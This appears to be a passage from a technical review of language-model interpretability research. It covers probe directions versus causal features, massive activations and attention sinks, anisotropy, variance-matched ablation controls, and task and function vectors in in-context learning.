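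In two larger pretrained models, removing 256 directions reduced performance on the odd-or-even task by 71% (Pythia-160M) and 89% (Mamba-130M), while removing random subspaces reduced it by less than 3%. New probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases, so the erasure was usually incomplete.

The refitting result is convincing, but removing one direction can still erase a label. For the doubled bit, the difference of class means points along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0). The usual test goes wrong by removing the probe's weight direction instead. LEACE would have erased the odd-or-even label with a rank-1 edit, and using it here would show how much of the damage comes from losing the label and how much from losing the other directions that INLP removed. Random directions of equal dimension can also hold much less variance than the directions being tested. The study matched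 the variance in its single-direction tests, where removing the random directions lowered performance by at most 0.4%.

### What a probe reads and what changes the answer

A probe's direction can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated the two in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false, and applied an existing truth probe to the last token's hidden state at layer 20. A sparse autoencoder split each state into features, which are vectors dᵢ with strengths fᵢ.

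They ranked all 16,384 features first by |w·dᵢ|, which measures how closely a feature's direction dᵢ aligns with the probe's weights w, and then by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how much a small change in the feature's strength would affect the answer. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Still, most of the features that the probe weights heavily were not among those to which the answer is most sensitive.

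They then subtracted sets of features from the hidden state. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random sets flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score by 24%, while removing the shared features changed it by 5%. The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case, so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown.

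The gap was smaller when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. Part of the gap also comes from how the features were selected, because the second ranking picks features for their influence on the answer. The value of |w·dᵢ| also doesn't depend on whether a feature is active, and subtracting a feature with strength 0 changes nothing, however well it lines up with the probe. When Tiwari and colleagues took the features' strengths into account, the 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 with the highest |w·dᵢ|. The probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses, and its score on real inputs is more informative.

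In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced the network's feedforward parts with transcoders, which approximate each part's output as a sum of a few learned features. For each prompt, they traced back through the network to find which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the most likely next token. They then removed the features found only in the first trace, only in the second, or in both, using 50 prompts for each of four concepts. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

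| Concept | Probe score before and after removing probe-only features | Next token changed: probe-only removed | Token-only removed | Shared removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 → 41.3 | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 → −12.1 | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 → −16.4 | 0% | 92% | 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 → 29.8 | 25% | 100% | 67% |

For three concepts, removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score but never the predicted token. With 50 prompts, this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. For truthfulness, removing them changed a quarter of the predictions. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing probe-only features changed no predictions for any concept, but the truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, so the truthfulness result is weak evidence.

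The token-only sets in Gemma were also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets, and their features were chosen because they supported the predicted token, so rates near 100% are expected. The rates of zero are more informative, but they apply only to the most likely next token. In one of the paper's examples, a harassment report quotes a toxic message, and the model continues with "removed". The toxicity features might still change that word's probability without changing its rank, or affect a later sentence that describes the message.

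## Where high-variance directions come from and whether they matter

Ablating a direction changes the hidden states more when they vary more along that direction. This biases the tests in the previous section toward high-variance directions, whatever information those directions contain. In the middle layers of many language models, a single direction holds more than 90% of the variance, and a small share of the tokens can account for most of the variance along it.

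### A few extreme values

An outlier dimension is a coordinate with far larger values or variance than the rest, and a massive activation is a single extreme value. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) cites earlier work that found values up to 100,000 times as large as the others. In its example from Gemma-2-2B, coordinate 334 averages 2,048 across the layers at the start-of-text token, 324 at the first word, and at most 147 at any later token.

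Rare extreme values can dominate the variance. Suppose that in one coordinate, one token in 100 has the value 1,000 and the rest have 0, while the other 767 coordinates have variance 1 each. The extreme coordinate has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, or 93% of the total, although 99% of the tokens have the same value in it. If only one token in 1,000 is extreme, the share falls to 57%.

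In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the share of variance in the top principal component of Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model with 768 dimensions. For comparison, they ran the same texts through three untrained copies with random weights.

| Location (layers counted from 1) | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| After layer 2 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
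| After layer 3 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| After layer 4 | 92.7% | 3.8–4.9% |
| After layer 7 | 92.4% | 3.8–4.4% |
| After layer 10 | 78.1% | 4.1–4.6% |
| After layer 12 | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After the final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

The concentration therefore comes from training and arises in the first four layers rather than in the embedding. It disappears at the end because the final normalisation shrinks the extreme vectors most.

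The share also depends on the length of the texts. In a separate test halfway through the same model, it was 88% for texts of 128 tokens, 67% for 512 tokens and 33% for 2,049 tokens. We would expect this if the extreme values occur mainly near the start of a text. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, they occur almost entirely at the first token. When Delisle and Tan left that token out, the top component's share fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama. It was still 88% in Pythia-160M and 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so these models must have extreme values at other tokens too. Recording only the last token of each prompt can therefore produce a very different cloud from recording every token.

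### Attention sinks

Massive activations appear to help the model control its attention. An attention head's weights over the available tokens must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. Many heads put it on an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention although its content is irrelevant. Heads can learn to detect a sink that has a massive activation because, after normalisation, a hidden state with one huge coordinate is nearly the same in every text.

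Early feedforward blocks produce these values. Delisle and Tan removed the top component's direction from the output of a single feedforward block and measured the text-prediction loss. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this in the second layer raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91, close to the 11.8 of a model that gives every token the same probability. Removing a random direction left the loss at 2.60. In Pythia-160M, the same edit in the fourth layer, where the top component's share reaches 93%, raised the loss from 3.98 to 4.75.

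Restoring the component's original value at a middle layer then reduced the loss only to 10.82 in Llama and 4.52 in Pythia, so the layers in between must depend on it.

In DINOv2, an image transformer, the top component held 96% of the variance across image patches. When Delisle and Tan made 50 neurons that are active at extreme patches write to an extra token instead, the component's share across the patches fell to 4%. A few neurons can evidently produce nearly all of this concentration of variance.

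### Rare tokens and Adam

Older explanations of anisotropy start from the embedding matrix and concern the mean offset. Many models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so each token's row e also determines that token's score. Suppose the final hidden state is h, the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, and the correct next token is t. One step of plain gradient descent with step size η then changes the rows by

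+η(1 − pₜ)h for the correct token, and −ηpᵢh for every other token

Rare tokens are almost never the correct next token, so nearly all updates to their embeddings push them away from the current hidden state. Gao and colleagues (2019) and Biś and colleagues (2021) argued that these updates make the embeddings drift in a common direction.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) point out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that this explanation is incomplete. The probabilities of the other tokens sum to 1 − pₜ, so the pushes away from h exactly cancel the pull towards it, and the mean of the rows doesn't change even though individual rows move.

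However, most language models are trained with the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. Rare tokens usually have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their updates. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.6, a common token 0.3 and a rare token 0.1. Plain gradient descent moves their embeddings by 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 times ηh, which sum to 0. If Adam makes the rare token's update four times as large, the changes become 0.4, −0.3 and −0.4 times ηh, so the mean embedding moves away from h.

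Coupled Adam replaces Adam's separate estimates of gradient size for each token's embedding with their average over the vocabulary. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained nine pairs of models with 125 to 760 million parameters, each pair differing only in how the optimiser treated the embeddings. The mean-norm ratio of the embeddings was 0.63 to 0.82 with ordinary Adam and 0.01 to 0.03 with Coupled Adam. In the smallest model trained on the most text, Coupled Adam raised the correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings of word similarity from 0.05 to 0.57. It also gave a lower loss in eight of the nine pairs, though the differences were small.

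This is strong evidence that Adam causes most of the offset in the embedding matrix. The offset does not explain the high-variance direction in the middle layers, which remains after centring. The centred embeddings of Pythia-160M are also hardly more uneven than those of an untrained model. Measuring the top component layer by layer in a model trained with coupled Adam would show whether the offset and the middle-layer direction are connected.

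### Self-attention as a cause

Rare tokens are not the only cause of the mean offset, because models without them have it too. Godey and colleagues tested models that read and predict single characters or bytes, and found average cosines at least as high as in models with ordinary tokens. In speech transformers, the average was at least 0.2 in every layer. But a transformer architecture doesn't guarantee an offset. The image transformer MiT had averages near 0, as did most convolutional image networks, which have no self-attention.

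Godey and colleagues suggest that the offset helps make attention sharp, meaning concentrated on a few tokens. An attention head computes a query vector q for the token that receives information and a key vector kⱼ for each token j that could supply it. The softmax of the products q·kⱼ gives the attention weights. When they added the same vector to every input of an untrained layer, attention became sharper. Attention also became sharper as a BERT model trained, while the average query and the average key came to point in similar directions in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones.

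The alignment of the two averages cannot itself sharpen attention. If we write kⱼ as the average key k̄ plus a deviation kⱼ′, then

q·kⱼ = q·k̄ + q·kⱼ′

The first term is the same for every token j, so the softmax cancels it. A large average query can still matter, because its contribution to the score of each deviation kⱼ′ is the same for every querying token. All tokens then give more attention to the same few keys, which is how an attention sink works. This may be what links the offset to sharp attention, but the experiment on training shows only that the two developed together.

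Machina and Mercer (2024) objected, in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, that the larger Pythia models are nearly isotropic. Delisle and Tan's figures suggest that this depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the top component held 93% of the variance halfway through the model but only 11% after the last layer. In untrained copies of Pythia-160M, the top component stayed at 4–5% throughout, which also counts against the idea that the architecture alone makes the variance unequal.

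### Tangent directions

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, propose a cause that depends on how gradients act on curved surfaces. They assume that the representations around any point lie close to a smooth surface with few dimensions. The tangent plane is the plane that touches the surface at that point. Moving a short distance t along the surface covers a distance of about t within the tangent plane, but departs from the plane by a much smaller distance, roughly proportional to t². On a circle of radius 1, moving 0.1 along the curve covers 0.0998 along the tangent and departs from it by 0.005.

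A weight matrix's gradient for one token is δxᵀ, where x is the centred input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. These inputs lie mostly in the tangent plane, so training mostly changes how the matrix acts on tangent directions. Later layers then rely more on these directions, which further strengthens the gradients along them. Bernas and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest for frequent tokens, whose embeddings stay within a smaller region during training.

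They tested the idea on ten models, using the leading principal components of hidden states from early in training as a stand-in for the tangent plane. They compared the gradient's squared size per dimension in this subspace with that in a perpendicular subspace of equal dimension. At the first layer's input in EuroBERT-610m, the ratio was 10.7 early in training and 9.3 late. At the last layer's input, it fell from 20.6 to 1.6. Many other ratios were far higher, especially early in training.

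Such ratios would appear even if the theory were wrong. The gradient's effect along a unit vector u is the sum of δ(x·u) over the tokens. If every δ were random noise unrelated to x, the average squared size of this sum would still be proportional to the variance along u. Principal components hold the most variance, so they would have the largest gradients anyway. Dividing the gradient in each subspace by the variance there would correct for this. The theory also does not explain why one direction comes to dominate the others, or why the extreme values appear at the first token.

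### The size of a change and its effect

Let g be the gradient of an output, such as the loss, with respect to the hidden state h. To first order, changing h by a small vector δ changes the output by g·δ. Mean ablation along a unit vector u removes u·(h − μ), where μ is the mean, and therefore changes the output by about

−(u·g) × (u·(h − μ))

The effect of a change along a direction u is the output's sensitivity to u times the size of the change. The average squared size is the variance along u. If sensitivity and size are independent, the average squared effect is this variance times the average squared sensitivity.

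For example, suppose direction A has a standard deviation of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.01, and direction B has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 2. Removing A typically changes the output by 0.1, while removing B changes it by 0.4, even though B has 1/2,500 of A's variance.

This approximation fails for massive activations because of normalisation. Scaling the state (100, 3) to length 1 gives (0.9996, 0.030). If the first coordinate grows by 10%, the result is (0.9996, 0.027), so the next layer receives almost the same input. But if we set the first coordinate to 0, the result is (0, 1), and the second coordinate reaches the next layer 33 times as strong as before. Removing an extreme value can therefore change the output greatly even when small changes to that value barely affect it.

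### What the top component contributes

Delisle and Tan tested the top component by replacing its value with its average over all tokens and, separately, with its average at the same position in other texts. The table gives the text-prediction loss after editing a layer halfway through each model.

| Model | Unchanged | Overall average | Average for the position | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
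| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 3.938 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.975 | 4.198 | 4.054 | 3.986 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 2.599 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 2.585 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | 3.089 | 2.761 | 2.759 |

Replacing the component with its overall average did a lot of damage, but in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, using the average for each position worked almost as well as keeping the original value. These models depend on an extreme value at the right position, and that value is nearly the same across texts. The component has a huge variance because its value differs between positions, and it does almost nothing to distinguish one text from another. In Pythia and Qwen, position explains less of the variance, which fits the finding that their extreme values are not confined to the first token.

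Probes lead to a similar conclusion. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on four tasks, such as identifying a review's sentiment or a news story's subject. With the full hidden states of eight models, average accuracy was 79% to 86%, and removing the top component changed it by at most 0.2 percentage points. With the top component alone, accuracy was 38% to 40%, while guessing would give about 35% if the classes were equally common. The probes used hidden states averaged over each text's tokens, which hides some differences between positions.

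Any score that weights errors by variance has the same problem. Delisle and Tan trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to reconstruct 33% of the variance outside the top component. Because the top component held 99.89% of the total variance, this failure lowered the score by only 0.04 percentage points.

### When large coordinates do matter

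Fine-tuned models can store the answer to a task in a high-variance coordinate. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) found that a single outlier dimension can be nearly enough to solve the task a model was fine-tuned on. This is consistent with the results for general text. Fine-tuning on a task with two answers rewards the model for separating two groups of hidden states, which creates variance along the line between them. A direction can then have high variance because it contains the answer.

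Roh and colleagues claim more broadly that large coordinates in ordinary language models represent subject knowledge. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer and tested the models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. For each subject, they ranked the coordinates by how much zeroing them hurt performance. Zeroing the most damaging coordinate lowered average accuracy from 56.5% to 42.0% in Gemma-2-2B and from 73.3% to 22.0% in Qwen3-8B, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

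Picking the most damaging of several thousand coordinates using only 50 questions per subject exaggerates the damage. Zeroing even the 100th most damaging coordinate in Gemma lowered the score by 2.3 points, or about one question in 50. This selection effect is far too small to explain a 51-point drop, but the drop could come from disrupting the attention sink rather than from deleting knowledge. Zeroing a coordinate with a large mean also causes spoofing.

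Roh and colleagues ranked coordinates by magnitude to find important ones without testing each one. They averaged each coordinate over the tokens of a text, took the absolute value, and averaged over texts and layers. The top 100 coordinates included 89% of the ten that did the most damage when zeroed, whereas 100 random coordinates out of Gemma's 2,304 would include about 4%. Magnitude is therefore a good guide to this damage, but the ranking mainly detects large mean offsets, so it does not show that high-variance coordinates are important.

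Some large coordinates respond to content. On biology questions, 73% of the 100 tokens with the highest values in Gemma's coordinate 2106 were biological terms, such as "mitochondria". Roh and colleagues therefore steered with the usual difference of means but added it only in the coordinates with the highest magnitude. In 34 of 57 subjects, this gave better accuracy than steering every coordinate. If the two methods were equally good and never tied, one of them would do better in at least 34 subjects about 19% of the time, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

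### Keeping the variance and losing the text

Salfati's *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports the opposite experiment, which kept only the leading principal components in blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 47 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
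|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Keeping a high share of the variance is not enough to preserve the model's predictions, since losing even the last 0.1% triples the perplexity. But the experiment does not compare the leading components with other sets of directions of the same size, and eight random directions might do even worse. Most of GPT-2's variance also comes from the first token, so "95% of the variance" describes that token much better than the rest of the text. Computing the components without the first token, and leaving its hidden state unchanged, would better test how much the other tokens need their own high-variance directions.

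Salfati expresses a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity, reports that sensitivity is about the same for all 768 directions, and concludes that importance is spread widely. But variance is concentrated in a few directions, so by this formula importance should be too. The formula probably fails here because it averages over tokens. For most tokens, the top component hardly varies, and the prediction depends on components with a small share of the total variance.

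Salfati also compared two sets of 128 directions in a middle block of Mistral 7B: those with the most variance and those that best predict the final block's output. The subspaces they span overlapped by 4%, measured by average squared cosine, compared with 3.1% expected for two random subspaces of this size. High-variance directions were therefore about as likely as any others to be predictive.

### Concept directions and the unembedding matrix

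The finding by Acharya and colleagues that concept directions avoid high-variance directions seems to support Salfati. However, the variance in question is that of the unembedding matrix, not of the hidden states, and it is closer to a measure of sensitivity. If the final hidden state changes by δ, the average squared change in the tokens' scores is δᵀΣδ, where Σ is the average of γγᵀ over the matrix's rows γ. Acharya and colleagues used the eigenvectors of Σ. High-variance directions of Σ are therefore those in which a change of a given size moves the scores most. (Part of this movement may be a shift shared by all tokens, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

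This also helps to explain their steering experiment. They split each concept direction into three parts, one in the top 10% of these eigenvectors, one in the bottom 10%, and one in the rest, and added the parts separately at four layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the top part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the bottom part by 1.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were 383% and 223%. If the top part moves the scores more, we would expect it to be more disruptive. However, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not show this pattern. After seeing the results, the researchers also chose which steering strengths to highlight.

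Grammatical information is evidently spread over the whole space, although Acharya and colleagues suggest that the top directions are reserved for grammar. Probes for part of speech were more accurate on the top 10% of directions than on the bottom 10% in six of eight models, but by at most 5.2 percentage points. They were 51% to 64% accurate on either set and 78% to 86% accurate on the full hidden state.

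### Controls with matching variance

A random direction is a weak control in an anisotropic cloud because it usually holds very little variance, on average 1/d of the total in d dimensions. The top component of Pythia-160M holds 92% of the variance in 768 dimensions, about 710 times as much as an average random direction. Removing it raised the loss by 0.223, about 20 times the increase of 0.011 from removing a random direction. Because the two differ so much in variance, this comparison can't show that the top component is special. It also doesn't prove that the component is unimportant, since the increase in loss need not be proportional to the variance removed.

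A better control has the same variance as the candidate but points elsewhere. Random sign flips are a simple way to build one:

1. Compute the eigenvectors e₁, …, e_d of the covariance matrix C and their eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d.
2. Write the candidate unit vector u in terms of the eigenvectors, with coordinates aᵢ = eᵢ·u.
3. Flip the sign of each coordinate with probability ½ and add up the results to get a new unit vector v.
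4. Ablate v in the same way as u, and repeat with many random sets of signs.

The variance along a unit direction u = a₁e₁ + … + a_de_d is a₁²λ₁ + … + a_d²λ_d, where e_i and λ_i are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Flipping the signs of some coefficients gives a direction v with the same variance, because the squares don't change. For example, in a 100-dimensional cloud with eigenvalues of 100, 25 and 98 ones, the direction u = 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ has a variance of 36 + 16 = 52, while a random direction averages 2.23. The direction v = 0.6e₁ − 0.8e₂ also has a variance of 52, but its cosine similarity with u is −0.28.

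For a subspace, we apply the same sign flips to every basis vector. The new basis is still orthonormal, and the states have the same covariance matrix in the new subspace as in the original. If ablating the candidate subspace does more damage than ablating nearly all of the sign-flipped controls, its variance alone cannot explain the difference.

The method needs a candidate that is spread over many eigenvectors. It fails if u is the top principal component, because flipping its sign gives the same line and no other direction has as much variance. We can instead move each hidden state in a random direction by the same distance as the ablation moved it. This matches the size of the edit but can create states that no real input produces. If the variance comes from a few extreme tokens, we can also leave those tokens unchanged and compute the covariance matrix from the rest. In GPT-2, this lowers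 the top component's share of the variance from 97% to 4%, which is still about 30 times the average for a random direction, so the controls need matching even then.

Ablating two directions with equal variance can also change individual tokens by different amounts. One direction may have extreme values at 1% of tokens and be constant elsewhere, while another varies moderately at every token. Ablating the first leaves most tokens almost unchanged, while ablating the second changes nearly all of them. Researchers should also compare the typical size of the edit at the tokens that matter for the task. Apart from the single-direction tests in the probe-refitting study, most of the experiments in the previous section matched only the number of dimensions.

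## Task subspaces tested in language models

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model may continue with "Yellow", although the prompt never states the task. Two studies from 2023 suggested that the model condenses such examples into a single vector, and most later work on task subspaces builds on these studies.

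### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this idea with whole-state patching:

1. Run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and record the last arrow's hidden state at a middle layer. This is the task vector.
2. Run the model on the real query alone, "Corn →", and replace the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector.
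3. Let the remaining layers compute the answer.

The state is recorded after a dummy query, "Plum →", because a state recorded after the real query, "Corn →", could already contain the answer "Yellow". The state from the dummy query can help only by supplying the task.

Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the patched models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. Without examples or a task vector, accuracy was 10–20%. In a harder test, Hendel and colleagues left the examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another.

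| Task in the prompt | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the prompt's task, no insertion | Accuracy on the inserted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capital letter | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The output mostly followed the inserted vector, even though the later layers could still attend to the original examples. This is good evidence that the hidden state of one token is sufficient to set the task. Because the experiment replaced every dimension of that state, it provides no evidence that a small subspace would be sufficient. The vectors formed a separate cluster for each task, and the centres of the 18 clusters span at most 17 dimensions, but the experiment did not test whether replacing only those dimensions would set the task.

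### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that bring task information to the last token. They averaged each head's output at that token over many prompts for the same task. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, inserted one head's average output at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They kept the heads with the largest average effect across tasks, 10 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task.

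The table shows accuracy on six tasks before and after adding the function vector about a third of the way through the model. It covers only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten examples.

| Model | Query alone | With function vector | Shuffled examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
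| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Adding the average of the whole hidden state to GPT-J's queries without examples raised accuracy only to 9.5%, so the choice of heads matters. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence about what a word usually makes someone think of, adding the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from nearly 0% to about 60%.

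Adding a function vector steers the model, so these results show controllability. The head-by-head test shows that some heads' outputs can partly restore the task, but not that the model needs them. A function vector has much less effect when it is added at a late layer, so Todd and colleagues infer that it triggers further computation in later layers instead of adding the answer directly.

The attention heads that represent a task most consistently may not be the ones that most affect the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads by their causal effect and, separately, by how similar their representations of a task stay across prompt formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The second ranking measures only correlation with the task. The top 20 heads on the two lists hardly overlapped, although the two groups occur in similar layers.

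### A triangle of tasks

If a prompt fits several tasks, a single task vector can't describe what the model has inferred. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) gives a more precise account, in which the hidden state mixes the vectors of known tasks according to how probable each task is.

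They trained small transformers from scratch on rolls of biased dice, on linear regression problems, and on Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Each task was a particular die, set of regression weights or chain. The models for dice and Markov chains had six layers and 128 dimensions. With three tasks, the proposed structure of a hidden state h is

h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν

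where μ is the mean state at that position in the sequence and ν depends only on the current token. The task vector θₖ is the average state for task k after a long sequence, minus the overall mean. The weights β are never negative and sum to 1, so the possible mixtures fill a triangle with one task at each corner. For K tasks the shape is a simplex with K corners.

For example, suppose die 1 shows a six half the time, and dice 2 and 3 each show a six a quarter of the time. Before any rolls, each die has probability 1/3, and the mixture is at the centre of the triangle. After two sixes, the probabilities are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The task vectors sum to zero, so θ₂ + θ₃ = −θ₁ and the mixture equals ½θ₁, so the hidden state has moved halfway from the centre to the first corner.

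In the trained models, the fitted weights closely followed the true probabilities. The mixtures explained nearly all the variance in most layers, but only 60% and 52% in the last two layers of the Markov model. To test whether the models use the triangle, Yan and colleagues replaced the part of each state in the triangle's plane with a randomly chosen mixture. They measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those the chosen mixture implies. The replacement lowered this divergence from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. Relabelling or rotating the corners within the same plane gave 0.14 to 0.20, so the positions of the corners matter as well as the plane.

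This is strong evidence that a two-dimensional subspace is enough to control which task these small models infer. The test is more informative than adding an arbitrarily large vector because the inserted mixtures lie within the range that the models produce.

### Unfamiliar tasks

Six probabilities that sum to 1 have five degrees of freedom, so the model needs directions outside the plane to distinguish all possible dice, including those absent from training. Yan and colleagues trained more models on three common tasks, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and varying numbers of rare tasks. With enough rare tasks, the models also learned to handle tasks outside the training set, and the states for these tasks were nearly perpendicular to the plane of the common ones.

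Subspaces can easily be nearly perpendicular by chance in 128 dimensions, but the overlap was high early in training and fell to chance level only as the models learned to generalise. Yan and colleagues then removed either the common tasks' plane or a second, perpendicular subspace. The table gives the resulting damage as a share of the improvement that context normally brings.

| Data | Plane removed: common tasks | Plane removed: unfamiliar tasks | Second subspace removed: common tasks | Second subspace removed: unfamiliar tasks |
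|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |

Removing random subspaces of the same rank eliminated only 2–3% of the model's benefit from context. This difference is evidence that the model needs both subspaces, but the percentages probably exaggerate the damage. Values above 100% mean that the model predicted worse than it would have without any context, which is a sign of spoofing. The researchers also found the second subspace by optimisation and subtracted more than the state's full projection onto it, which reverses the subspace's contents instead of erasing them.

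The triangle also requires tasks whose context has a compact summary. In a fourth experiment, each task was a long string of nested brackets mixed in with random symbols, and no single vector per task could describe the hidden states. The number of brackets still open left 58–84% of the variance in these states unexplained, while the full bracket history left about 3% unexplained.

In pretrained models, the evidence is only correlational. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed 128 statements by one of three personas, the fitted weight of the correct persona at layer 6 rose from 1/3 to 0.95. Twelve pretrained models showed a similar movement towards known tasks, with one partial exception, but Yan and colleagues did not intervene on any of them.

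### Separability and alignment

For classification tasks, we can say more exactly what the examples in a prompt need to change. Suppose the possible answers are "positive" and "negative", with unembedding rows γ₊ and γ₋. The model prefers "positive" when (γ₊ − γ₋)·h is above zero. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, split accuracy into two requirements:

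- **Separability** is the largest share of final hidden states that any flat boundary through the origin puts on the correct side. Accuracy can't exceed it.
- **Alignment** means that the best separating direction matches γ₊ − γ₋ and that no other word scores higher than the two labels. With perfect alignment, accuracy equals separability.

For example, suppose positive reviews have the state (1, 3) and negative reviews have the state (−1, 3), so the first axis separates them. If γ₊ − γ₋ is (0, 1), both states score 3 and the model classifies every review as positive. If γ₊ − γ₋ is (1, 0), the states score 1 and −1, and the model classifies every review correctly.

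In Llama 2 70B, separability rose in the early layers and then levelled off, while alignment rose later. States from prompts without examples were almost as separable as those from prompts with eight examples, although accuracy differed by about 80 percentage points. The examples therefore mainly improved alignment. Part of this improvement is learning which words to answer with, since a model without examples might call a review "great" instead of "positive".

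These trends are correlations, but Yang and colleagues also ablated attention heads by setting their outputs to zero. Previous-token heads attend to the token immediately before the current one. Induction heads find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed, which lets them retrieve labels from the examples.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Main effect on the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
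| None | 80.57% | |
| Top 10% of previous-token heads | 33.11% | Lower separability |
| Top 10% of induction heads | 2.50% | Lower alignment |
| As many random heads | 79.13% | Almost none |

Both groups of heads are therefore necessary for normal performance, though zeroing their outputs may also cause spoofing. Guessing among a few labels would give far more than 2.5% accuracy, so without induction heads the model must usually have answered with words that weren't among the labels.

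Yang and colleagues also kept only the ten leading principal components of the hidden states and applied the unembedding matrix directly. This improved accuracy by more than 10% just after alignment began to rise. Keeping ten components failed on the science questions in the section on low-dimensionality, but the remaining variation there came from general web text. Here all the states come from one classification task, so the label causes much more of the variance. Because the test skips the later layers, it shows that the leading directions contain a readable answer, but not that the model could continue with those directions alone.

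### Swapping relations in Llama-3-8B

Late layers align hidden states with the answer, so a subspace there can appear to represent the task when it represents only the answer. This problem affects the concept-subspace experiments in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The experiments used 34 relations, such as that between a country and its capital, from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt had 12 examples.

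One study computed the cross-covariance between the query's hidden states at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and a matrix of target labels. The directions covering 98% of the squared singular values formed a 73-dimensional subspace. The study then copied parts of the hidden state from a run with correct examples into a run of the same query with corrupted examples. Accuracy with correct examples was 66.0%.

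| Part copied | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Learned subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything outside it | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole state | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

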